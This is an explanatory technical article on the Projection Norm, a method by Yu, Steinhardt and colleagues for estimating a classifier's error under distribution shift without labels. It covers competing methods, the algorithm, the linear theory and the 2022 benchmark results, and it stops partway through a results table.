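# The Projection Norm: Yu, Steinhardt and colleagues on predicting a model's error without labels

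## The problem of estimating error without labels

The Projection Norm, or ProjNorm, is a number meant to indicate how often a classifier will be wrong on new, unlabeled data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, and a label is the correct class for an input. Yaodong Yu, Zitong Yang, Alexander Wei, Yi Ma and Jacob Steinhardt, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (2022). Steinhardt gave a talk on it at an online workshop on March 10 that year, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July.

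The starting point is a trained classifier, the labeled data used to train it, and a batch of m new inputs without labels. The unknown is the test error, the share of the batch that the classifier gets wrong:

TestError = (1/m) Σⱼ 1{C(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ}

Here C(xⱼ) is the class the model outputs for input xⱼ, yⱼ is the correct class, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Everything in the formula is available except the yⱼ.

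Yu and colleagues sought a score that rises and falls with the error from one test set to another, which is slightly easier than estimating the error itself. They judged scores by two statistics. R² is the share of the variation in true error that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for, and it equals 1 when all the points lie on the line. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares only the order of the test sets and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). A score that always equaled half the true error would reach 1 on both statistics without being an error rate. Converting such a score into a percentage requires fitting the line to some test sets whose error is already known.

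### Why a validation set is not enough

Engineers usually estimate a model's error by counting its mistakes on labeled data they have set aside, called the validation set. The count is a fair guide as long as future inputs are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. After a shift, the validation set still measures the error on the old distribution, which may differ from the error on the new one.

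*WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts by Koh and colleagues, includes a tumor-detection task called Camelyon17. A model classifies small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals as tumor or normal tissue. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained on patches from three of the hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of validation patches from those three, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two. If the other two hospitals relied on the validation figure, they would expect about 3 errors per 100 patches, but the network would make about 21 at one and 33 at the other. Both would have plenty of unlabeled patches, but a pathologist would have to examine them before anyone could count the errors.

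The same problem occurs outside medicine. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, examined a dozen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The networks' accuracy differed from their original test accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points on naturally shifted images, such as sketches and video frames, and 33 points on artificially corrupted images.

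In a covariate shift, the inputs x change, but the rule p(y|x) linking them to the correct labels y does not. For example, another hospital's slides have a different stain color, but the same cells still count as tumor. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common, but p(x|y), which describes how each class looks, stays the same. This happens at a clinic with a higher share of cancer patients. The Camelyon17 training and test sets each contain equal numbers of the two classes, so label shift cannot explain the drop there.

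### Why every method needs an assumption

Unlabeled data show which inputs arrive and what the model outputs for them, but the correct labels could in principle be anything. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, illustrate this with a model trained to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1. If 0 and 1 swap definitions after training and nothing else changes, a model that was nearly always right becomes nearly always wrong. No calculation on the images can detect the swap, because the images and the model's outputs stay the same.

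Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the training distribution exactly, labels included, as well as the distribution of test inputs, we can't determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p(y|x) for the test data. If we knew that p(y|x), we could also write down the best possible classifier for the test data, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

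It follows that no single method can work for every shift. The following example is from Garg and colleagues, with numbers added. Inputs are points on a line, and the two classes form bell curves of equal width. The classes are equally common in training, and the test inputs follow the same two curves but with 80% of the weight on the curve for class 0. Suppose the model outputs class 0 for a test input exactly halfway between the peaks. In training, half of such inputs belonged to class 0. The same unlabeled test batch could result from covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, half of such inputs still belong to class 0, so the output is wrong 50% of the time. Under label shift, class 0 is now four times as common as class 1, so the output is wrong only 20% of the time.

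If covariate shift holds and the test inputs stay within the range of the training inputs, a standard remedy is to count errors on the labeled examples, weighting each by p_test(x)/p_train(x), which is how many times as common its input is in the test distribution as in the training distribution. Steinhardt and his co-authors raised two objections in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. The weighted estimate has very large, or even infinite, variance unless the two distributions are close. And the covariate shift assumption can't be tested without labels, so a violation can cause a failure that nobody notices.

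### Steinhardt's earlier work on the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats distribution shift partly as a problem of misplaced confidence. In its example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings performs badly on noisy ones but is still highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. One possible remedy is unsupervised risk estimation, which means estimating a model's expected loss, or risk, on a test distribution from unlabeled samples. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian posed this task in 2010. The error rate is one such risk. The task appealed to Steinhardt and his co-authors because a good risk estimate may be possible even when the test data look too different for accurate predictions, since the estimate then only has to be large. They wanted a single method that could consistently estimate, or at least bound, performance on new distributions across many tasks.

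Steinhardt and Liang, both at Stanford at the time, had a solution that assumes the input splits into three parts, or views, that are statistically independent once the class is fixed. It also assumes that the loss is a sum of contributions from the views. If all three views indicate the same class, that class is probably correct and the loss is small. If they indicate three different classes, the loss is probably large.

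The algorithm makes this precise with a matrix for each view, whose entry (i, j) is the average score for class i when the true class is j. Averages of products of scores across views can be computed from unlabeled data, and they are polynomial functions of these matrices and the class frequencies. Solving the resulting equations gives the matrices and frequencies, from which the algorithm computes the risk. The equations do not determine which recovered class is which, as in the example of the swapped digits, so the algorithm picks the matching with the lowest risk. The number of samples needed for a precision of ε grows as 1/ε² and polynomially in the number of classes. The guarantee does not require the test data to resemble the training data.

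Steinhardt and Liang tested their algorithm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made each image by interleaving the pixels of three different images of the same digit, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, dimmed the pixels of the test images to varying degrees, and estimated the risk accurately. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its three-view assumption holds, but the experiment did not test how often ordinary images satisfy that assumption. They called it the most restrictive part of their framework.

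Yu and colleagues cite this work as an earlier approach to the same task. ProjNorm uses pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct labels, and needs no views. It measures how a network's parameters differ after training on these pseudo-labels. Checking the model against its pseudo-labels would be useless, since the error would be zero by construction.

### The methods available in 2022

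By 2022 much of the research had turned to scores that take little computation for large neural networks but rest on less explicit assumptions. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) remarked that nobody had a good understanding of when most of the proposed methods would work. Yu and colleagues chose five of these methods for comparison.

**Average confidence.** A classification network ends in a softmax step, which turns its raw outputs into K positive numbers p₁, …, p_K that sum to 1, one for each class. The largest is the model's confidence in its prediction, and the score is its mean over the test inputs:

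ConfScore = (1/m) Σⱼ maxₖ pₖ(xⱼ)

A model is calibrated if 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Estimating accuracy from average confidence therefore assumes that the model is calibrated on the test data, but Guillory and colleagues found that networks are often overconfident there. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) later gave a geometric reason why the resulting error estimate tends to be too low. The estimate equals the distance from the softmax outputs to the pseudo-labels, and no other distribution of labels is closer to those outputs.

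Guillory and colleagues proposed using the drop in average confidence between the original data and the new data to estimate the drop in accuracy. For a fixed model and a fixed set of classes, the drop in confidence differs from average confidence only by a constant and a sign. Neither affects R², so Yu and colleagues' R² comparison applies to both measures.

**Entropy.** This score takes the whole softmax output into account:

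Entropy = (1/m) Σⱼ [−Σₖ pₖ(xⱼ) log pₖ(xⱼ)]

The inner sum is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely. The method assumes that outputs become more spread out as errors become more frequent, and it produces a score rather than a percentage.

**Averaged Threshold Confidence (ATC).** Garg and colleagues count low-scoring inputs instead of averaging confidence. Their method gives each input a score s, either the confidence or the negative entropy (Yu and colleagues used the latter). It sets a threshold t on labeled in-distribution validation data so that the share of examples with s < t equals the validation error. The predicted test error is the share of test inputs with s < t, which assumes that the same t still marks off the right share after the shift. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*,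 had tried fixed thresholds and found the estimates sensitive to the value chosen. They had no test labels to choose it by, whereas ATC chooses it using the validation labels.

A small invented example shows how far apart average confidence and ATC can be. A tumor classifier has the following confidences on five validation patches and five patches from a new hospital:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
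|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.902 |
| New hospital | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.780 |

Average confidence at the new hospital is 0.78, which implies an error of 22%. For ATC, suppose the model got one of the five validation patches wrong, an error of 20%. The threshold must then have one validation patch below it, so any value between 0.70 and 0.90 works. Three of the five new patches fall below it, so ATC predicts an error of 60%. (With two classes, confidence and negative entropy rank the patches identically, so either score gives this answer.) The correction by Guillory and colleagues subtracts the drop in mean confidence, 12.2 points, from the validation accuracy of 80%, which gives an error of about 32%. We would need labels to know which estimate is closest.

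All these scores are output-based, meaning they depend only on the model's outputs. If two test sets produce the same softmax outputs, they get the same score, no matter how much the model's true errors on them differ.

**Agreement between two models.** This method requires a second classifier, trained independently on in-distribution data. The score counts the test inputs on which the two differ, so that despite its name a high value indicates a high error:

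AgreeScore = (1/m) Σⱼ 1{C₁(xⱼ) ≠ C₂(xⱼ)}

If two models each have an error of ε, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that it was close to ε for networks whose training differed only in the random seed. They proved that disagreement and error are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. For inputs on which 80% of runs output class A and 20% output class B, calibration means that A is correct for 80% of the inputs and B for the rest. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and a single run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%.

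The equality held approximately under some of the shifts they tried and failed under others. Checking an ensemble's calibration on new data requires labels, and Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when a user most needs the estimate.

**Rotation prediction.** Deng and colleagues exploited a task whose labels cost nothing. Turn each test image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and have the network classify the angle:

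Rotation = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/4) Σᵣ 1{predicted angle of xⱼ turned by r ≠ r}

The network needs an additional output layer to predict the angles, trained jointly with the main task. The method assumes that accuracy on angles and accuracy on classes are linearly related across test sets. Deng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.977 between the two on synthetic variants of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 0.883 on a set of everyday photographs. They predicted accuracy using a line fitted to synthetic test sets with known labels. The method does not apply to text, and it suits the hospital example poorly because tissue under a microscope has no natural upright orientation.

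## How the Projection Norm is computed and why it should track error

ProjNorm compares two networks that start from the same parameters, one trained on the pseudo-labeled test inputs and the other on ordinary training data. The more the test inputs differ from the training inputs, the further apart the two networks should end up.

### The algorithm

Yu and colleagues assume that the classifier comes from fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained network on new data. An engineer starts with a pre-trained network, for example one trained on ImageNet, whose parameters form a long vector θ₀. Fine-tuning it on the n labeled training examples produces the classifier of interest, with parameters θ̂. Given m unlabeled test inputs, the algorithm has four steps:

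1. Run the classifier on every test input and record its prediction as the pseudo-label.
2. Take a fresh copy of θ₀ and fine-tune it on the m pseudo-labeled test inputs for T steps of stochastic gradient descent. Each step changes all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a small random batch. The result is θ̃.
3. Take another fresh copy of θ₀ and fine-tune it in the same way on m examples from the training set, with their true labels. The result is the reference model, θ_ref.
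4. Output the Euclidean distance between the two parameter vectors:

ProjNorm = ‖θ_ref − θ̃‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (θ_ref,ᵢ − θ̃ᵢ)² )

Step 2 needs a fresh copy because the classifier θ̂ already outputs every pseudo-label, so training it further would mostly raise its confidence. A network that starts from θ₀ has to relearn the task from the pseudo-labeled test inputs, and it can recover only the information about θ̂ that those inputs contain. It recovers less when the test inputs overlap less with the training inputs.

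One could also measure the distance from θ̃ to θ̂ directly, which would make step 3 unnecessary. But θ̂ was usually trained on many more examples than θ̃, so part of that distance would reflect the extra training. Yu and colleagues therefore used a separate reference model in their main experiments, although both choices worked about equally well.

By default they used 10,000 test images and 1,000 training steps. The code that Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) published with the paper trains the classifier and the reference model once, saves them, and computes the score for one shifted test set at a time. Its example commands use 500 steps with batches of 128 images, or about six passes over 10,000 images. The commands also use the same random seed for both networks, presumably so that chance differences don't affect the distance.

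### What each step costs

Nearly all the computation is in the fine-tuning. Pseudo-labeling takes one pass of the test inputs through the network, as average confidence does, and the final subtraction is trivial, even for the 11 million parameters of ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network. The reference model is fine-tuned only once for a given m and T, but every new test set needs its own θ̃.

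Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, timed ProjNorm on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It took an average of 180 seconds per test set with ResNet18, 266 with the deeper ResNet50, and 576 with a wide 50-layer network. Their own score, which involves no training, took about 11 seconds with each network. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, used the size of a single gradient to avoid the repeated training.

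The method also requires more access than an output-based score does. The user needs the network's parameters, the pre-trained starting point and, for the default reference model, some of the training data.

### From a distance to an error rate

A ProjNorm of 2 has no meaning on its own, because the scale depends on the network, the learning rate and the number of training steps. The value is above zero even without a distribution shift, because θ̃ and θ_ref are trained on different examples. As with rotation prediction, converting it to an error percentage requires fitting a line to shifted datasets with known labels.

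Yu and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 18 types of corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. With ResNet18, the scores ranged from about 1.4 to 2.4. In a separate test, a line fitted to the corrupted sets predicted an error of 5.2% on the unmodified test images, and the true error was 5.6%.

The labels for this line don't have to come from the new distribution. In the tumor example, an engineer could blur or recolor labeled slides from the original hospitals, since the labels would still be correct. But each altered set requires its own fine-tuning run. At the speeds above, 90 sets would take about four and a half hours with ResNet18 and 14 hours with the wide network.

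A bigger difficulty is that the new hospital's slides must fall near the same line as the artificial ones. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) objected to other methods that fit a regression on labeled shifted data, because choosing suitable data requires knowing a lot about the shift beforehand. The same objection applies to ProjNorm whenever the user wants a percentage. The user must also refit the line for each task. In presentation slides, Yu and colleagues listed prediction across datasets, such as from CIFAR-10 to the 100-class CIFAR-100, as one of the method's limitations. Someone who only wants to know which of several hospitals has the highest error can skip the line and compare the scores.

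### The linear model

To explain why the distance should rise with the error, Yu and colleagues analyzed a simpler model. Each input x is a vector of d numbers, and the output is the weighted sum ⟨x, θ⟩ = Σᵢ xᵢθᵢ. The correct answer is a number instead of a class, and the loss is the squared difference between output and answer. The n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X, and their answers form a vector y. The m test inputs are the rows of X̃, and their unknown answers form ỹ. The same true vector θ* determines all the answers without noise, so Xθ* = y and X̃θ* = ỹ, and only the distribution of inputs can change between training and test (a covariate shift).

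The number of weights d is much larger than n, so infinitely many θ fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest norm. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs to θ, so θ never acquires a component perpendicular to all of them. The solution is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ* = Pθ*

The matrix P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the training inputs. It keeps the part of a vector that is a combination of training inputs and removes the part perpendicular to all of them. Training therefore recovers Pθ* and misses (I − P)θ*, and the test loss depends only on what it missed:

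TestLoss = (1/m)‖X̃θ̂ − ỹ‖² = (1/m)‖X̃(I − P)θ*‖²

If the test inputs lie within the span of the training inputs, the loss is zero. Otherwise the loss can be large, but the outputs on the test inputs, X̃θ̂ = X̃Pθ*, do not depend on the part of θ* that P removes, so no output-based method can measure that part in this model.

Fine-tuning on pseudo-labels repeats the same calculation with other data. The inputs are now X̃ and the labels are X̃θ̂. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest θ̃ that satisfies X̃θ̃ = X̃θ̂, which is P̃θ̂, where P̃ is the projection onto the span of the test inputs. This is the projection in the method's name. With θ̂ as the reference model, the distance becomes

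ProjNormLinear = ‖θ̂ − P̃θ̂‖₂

ProjNormLinear is the length of the part of θ̂ that is perpendicular to the test inputs. The loss depends instead on the part of θ* that lies along the test inputs but is perpendicular to the training inputs. Both are zero when the training and test inputs span the same space, and both tend to grow as the two spans differ more.

### A worked example

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0) and θ* = (1, 1). The correct answer is 1, and the smallest θ that produces it is θ̂ = (1, 0). The second coordinate is zero in training, so the data contain no information about its weight.

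The test input is (1, σ). The model outputs 1 for every σ, but the correct answer is 1 + σ. The loss is σ². Projecting θ̂ onto the direction of the test input gives P̃θ̂ = (1, σ)/(1 + σ²), so ProjNormLinear² = σ²/(1 + σ²).

| σ | Output | Correct answer | Loss | ProjNormLinear² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.9 |

ProjNormLinear ranks the three test inputs correctly, even though the model's output is the same for all of them. But ProjNormLinear cannot exceed the length of θ̂, which is 1 here, whereas the loss has no upper limit.

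Now let θ* = (1, b). The training answer is still 1 and θ̂ is still (1, 0), so ProjNormLinear does not change, but the loss becomes b²σ². At σ = 3, the loss is 0 if b = 0 and 900 if b = 10, but ProjNormLinear² is 0.9 in both cases. The inputs, training answers and outputs are also the same, so we can only assume the size of b. This is a simple example of the impossibility result by Garg and colleagues.

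With several unseen coordinates, ProjNormLinear can even be higher for the test input with the lower loss. Let the training input be (1, 0, 0) and θ* = (1, 0, 2). The test input (1, 3, 0) has a ProjNormLinear² of 0.9 and a loss of 0, because the coordinate that changed has no effect on the answer. The test input (1, 0, 1) has a ProjNormLinear² of 0.5 and a loss of 4.

Yu and colleagues ran a larger version of the favorable case, with two classes, 1,500 coordinates, 500 training inputs and 500 test inputs. The last 500 coordinates were zero in training and had standard deviation σ in the test data. The class was the sign of x₁ + x₁₅₀₀, the sum of a coordinate that varied in training and one that did not. As σ increased from 0 to 10, the test error and ProjNormLinear both rose, while average confidence stayed flat. The two relevant coordinates had equal weight (b = 1), so they did not test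 what happens when the unseen weight is much smaller or larger.

### A bound on the test loss

Yu and colleagues' Proposition 4.4 gives conditions under which ProjNormLinear bounds the loss from both sides. It uses the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered by how strongly the training inputs extend along them. The corresponding directions for the test inputs are v₁, v₂, …, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of X̃ᵀX̃ measure their strength. There are three assumptions:

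- One θ* determines the training and test answers without noise, as above.
- The projections of θ* onto the two spans have equal length: ‖Pθ*‖ = ‖P̃θ*‖.
- For some k smaller than m and n, the k strongest training directions span the same space as the k strongest test directions, and the remaining training directions are orthogonal to the remaining test directions.

The conclusion is

λₘ/m ≤ TestLoss / ProjNormLinear² ≤ λₖ₊₁/m

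(The proposition as printed calls the λⱼ eigenvalues of X̃ᵀX̃/m, but the definitions and the proof use those of X̃ᵀX̃.)

In the worked example with σ = 1, the equal-length assumption holds only if b ≈ 0.41 or b ≈ −2.41.

For the proof, let P₀ be the projection onto the k shared directions. Then P = P₀ + P⊥ and P̃ = P₀ + P̃⊥, where P⊥ and P̃⊥ project onto the remaining training and test directions. Training recovers the shared part of θ*, so the loss comes entirely from the remaining test directions:

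TestLoss = (1/m) Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ₖ₎ λⱼ⟨vⱼ, θ*⟩²

Every λⱼ in this sum lies between λₘ and λₖ₊₁, so the loss lies between λₘ/m and λₖ₊₁/m times ‖P̃⊥θ*‖². Subtracting the shared ‖P₀θ*‖² from both sides of the equal-length assumption gives ‖P̃⊥θ*‖² = ‖P⊥θ*‖². Projecting θ̂ onto the test span leaves only its shared part, so θ̂ − P̃θ̂ = P⊥θ* and ProjNormLinear² = ‖P⊥θ*‖². Substituting ProjNormLinear² for ‖P̃⊥θ*‖² in the range for the loss gives the bound.

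The proof requires the remaining directions to be orthogonal, so that P̃⊥P⊥ = 0. Yu and colleagues describe them as orthogonal in the text, but their formal condition only requires that the two spaces share only the zero vector. Two lines that cross at 45° meet this weaker condition, and then the bound can fail. One counterexample has training inputs (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), test inputs (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and θ* = (1, 1, √2 − 1). The other assumptions hold with k = 1, and both bounds equal 1, but the actual ratio is about 0.17.

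Even with orthogonality, the bounding factors depend on the test set. With the same training inputs, θ* = (1, 1, 1), and test inputs (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, s), all the assumptions hold for s between 0 and 3. The loss is s²/2, so it quadruples when s goes from 1 to 2, but ProjNormLinear is 1 in both cases.

The proof shows that, under the assumptions, ProjNormLinear equals ‖P⊥θ*‖, which depends on the test set only through k. Any two test sets with the same k therefore have the same score, however much their losses differ. The proposition still supports the method when harder shifts leave fewer shared directions, because a smaller k generally raises both ProjNormLinear and the upper factor λₖ₊₁/m, and so raises the highest loss the bound allows.

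### Checking the assumptions on a real network

The theory concerns linear models, and ProjNorm is for neural networks. Yu and colleagues connected the two with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network near its starting parameters by a linear function of the change in parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for x would change with each parameter. If we treat this list as the input vector, fine-tuning is approximately a linear regression. Yu and colleagues computed these vectors for 500,000 randomly chosen parameters of a pre-trained ResNet18. They used 5,000 images from the training set and 5,000 from each CIFAR-10-C test set. The regression therefore had far more weights than examples, as the theory requires.

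To check the equal-length assumption, Yu and colleagues fitted the linear model to each shifted dataset with its true labels and compared the length of the solution with that for the training data. On most of the datasets, the lengths were within a factor of 2. This difference can become much larger in the proof, which squares the lengths and subtracts the shared part. For example, if the squared lengths are 1 and 4 and the shared part accounts for 0.5 of each, the remainders are 0.5 and 3.5, which differ by a factor of 7.

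To check the assumption about directions, they compared the 300 strongest directions in the training data with those in the shifted data. Roughly the first 200 matched well, and later ones became closer to orthogonal. The proposition requires this pattern, but the comparison they plotted was for snow at the lowest severity, a mild shift. The eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank, so the two bounds can be far apart. For example, if λⱼ fell as 1/j, with k = 200 and m = 5,000, the upper bound would be about 25 times the lower one.

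Yu and colleagues also used ProjNormLinear on the NTK vectors to predict the error of the real, fine-tuned ResNet18 on CIFAR-10-C. Its R² was 0.914, compared with 0.962 for the full ProjNorm, and its rank correlation was 0.960. The linear version retains most of the predictive power, which is good evidence that the linear model captures something relevant about the network.

This result is weaker evidence for the proposition. ProjNormLinear ranged only from about 10.5 to 11.1 across these test sets, so its square rose by about 12%, while the error rose from roughly 10% to 80%. The network's error rate and the proposition's squared loss are different measures, but such different increases are hard to reconcile with a nearly constant ratio between loss and ProjNormLinear². The high R² reflects a steep line far from the origin, and the proposition does not predict that line's position.

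## What the 2022 experiments showed

The linear theory explains why ProjNorm might work on a neural network, but only experiments can show that it does. Yu and colleagues tested it against five existing methods on two image tasks and one language task.

### The test sets

The image tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three networks pre-trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG11, an older 11-layer design). They trained each for 20 passes over the CIFAR-10 training data or 50 over CIFAR-100. The shifted data were CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, with 90 corrupted test sets each.

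The language task was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and scored them on 12 test sets, one of them in-distribution. The shifts in the other test sets included swapped words, misspellings, added negations and sentences of mismatched length.

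For each network and task, Yu, Steinhardt and colleagues computed every method's score on every test set and compared the scores with the true errors using R² and ρ. They fitted the line behind each R² to the same test sets they judged it on, so a high R² doesn't show that the line would hold for a new kind of shift. The 90 image sets are altered copies of the same 10,000 photographs, so they are less varied than 90 sets of different photographs would be.

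### The main comparison

The R² values were as follows. Rotation prediction does not apply to text.

| Task | Network | Rotation | Average confidence | Entropy | Agreement | ATC | ProjNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.872 | 0.556 | 0.860 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.784 | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.739 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 0.826 | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.891 |
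| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 0.780 | 0.899 | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| MNLI | BERT | – | 0.516 | 0.533 | 0.318 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | – | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.621 |

ProjNorm had the highest R² in seven of the eight rows. The best of the other methods was usually ATC, which Garg and colleagues had found to be two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On CIFAR-100, ProjNorm's R² averaged 0.972 and ATC's averaged 0.939, so ProjNorm left 2.8% of the variation in error unexplained, compared with 6.1% for ATC.

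ProjNorm's lead over ATC was smaller on CIFAR-10, 0.935 against 0.913, and came entirely from ResNet18. The two methods were practically tied on ResNet50. On VGG11, ProjNorm scored 0.891 against ATC's 0.931 and beat only rotation prediction. The number of training steps seems to explain that loss, because ProjNorm reached 0.982 on the same network with 500 steps instead of the default 1,000.

Most methods put the corrupted image sets in nearly the right order. The average rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.991 for ProjNorm and 0.989 for ATC, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.992 and 0.980. ProjNorm's main advantage on images is therefore that the relationship between its scores and the actual error is closer to linear. This makes it easier to convert scores into error percentages, but a user who only wants to know which test set is worst would gain little from the extra fine-tuning.

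All the methods did much worse on text. ProjNorm's average R² of 0.603 beat ATC's 0.522 but still left 40% of the variation unexplained. By rank correlation (ρ), ProjNorm was the best method on RoBERTa, at 0.790. On BERT it scored 0.664, behind entropy (0.734), ATC (0.699) and average confidence (0.671). With only 12 test sets, these differences mean little. Swapping two neighbors in a method's ordering can change ρ by up to 0.077, which is more than the gap between ProjNorm and entropy. ProjNorm also varied little on BERT, from about 2.64 to 2.76, while the error ranged from roughly 10% to 50%, so small chance differences between fine-tuning runs could easily reorder the test sets.

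The ICML version has the same main results as the first public version and adds a test on FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images with natural shifts. On this dataset, ProjNorm's R² was 0.960 with ResNet50. Yu and colleagues did not report the number of test sets or the other methods' scores, so this result can't show whether ProjNorm's lead extends to natural shifts.

### Severe shifts

Most of the improvement came from test sets with high error. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet50, all the methods did well when the error was below 40%. Above that, average confidence and ATC often underestimated the error, but ProjNorm stayed close to its linear fit even at errors of 90%.

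The underprediction can be large. On the worst CIFAR-10 test sets, ResNet18's average confidence was still roughly 0.75 or higher, which implies an error of at most about 25%, but the true error was about 80%. Fitting a line corrects underprediction that is proportional to the error, so underprediction lowers R² only when it grows disproportionately as the error rises.

Later work has found the same weakness in confidence under severe shifts. A common safeguard is to discard a classifier's least confident predictions, which should remove many of its mistakes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that this method fell further short of the best possible selection as shifts grew stronger, in tests that included CIFAR-10-C. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that, for satellite imagery networks, the gain from discarding the least confident 10% shrank to zero as severity rose. For the most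 overconfident networks, discarding these predictions lowered accuracy. Confident mistakes lie above ATC's threshold, so ATC counts them as correct.

Yu and colleagues attribute ProjNorm's advantage to directions that are missing from the training data, which output-based methods cannot detect in the linear model.

### Steps, samples and the reference model

Fewer training steps often worked as well as the default 1,000. With ResNet18, cutting them to 200 raised R² on CIFAR-10 from 0.962 to 0.983 and lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 0.978 to 0.959. A learning rate ten times smaller had a similar effect, giving 0.986 on CIFAR-10 and 0.969 on CIFAR-100. Users can therefore cut the computation for fine-tuning by four-fifths with little loss, but they can't find the best setting for a new task without some labeled shifted data.

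The number of test inputs matters more. Yu and colleagues reduced m from 10,000 to 100, with these effects on R²:

| m | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.466 |

Yu, Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that the Projection Norm works reasonably well with as few as 1,000 or 2,000 inputs, but poorly with fewer. They conjectured that the method needs enough inputs for the fine-tuned network to generalize well. A sample of 100 CIFAR-100 images has only about one image per class.

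This experiment changed the number of images and the number of training steps together, because the number of steps was always m/10. The networks with 100 images had only 10 steps of training. The earlier runs with 200 steps help separate the two effects. On CIFAR-100, they gave an R² of 0.959 with 10,000 images and 0.942 with 2,000, so using a fifth of the images lowered R² only slightly by itself. There is no such comparison for m = 100, and some of the collapse there may come from the short training.

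In slides for a talk, Yu and colleagues listed the need for a large test set as one of the method's three limitations. Average confidence, by contrast, can be computed for a single input.

The choice of reference model made little difference. With 500 steps on CIFAR-10, replacing the separate reference model with the original classifier θ̂ changed R² from 0.980 to 0.989 on ResNet18 and from 0.972 to 0.980 on ResNet50, and left it at 0.982 on VGG11. The distances were larger, as we would expect from the classifier's longer training, but they were no less correlated with the error. A user who has the classifier and its pre-trained starting point can therefore compute ProjNorm without any training data.

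### Pseudo-labels and true labels

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned θ̃ on the true labels of the test data instead of the pseudo-labels. R² on CIFAR-10 fell sharply with all three networks:

| | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
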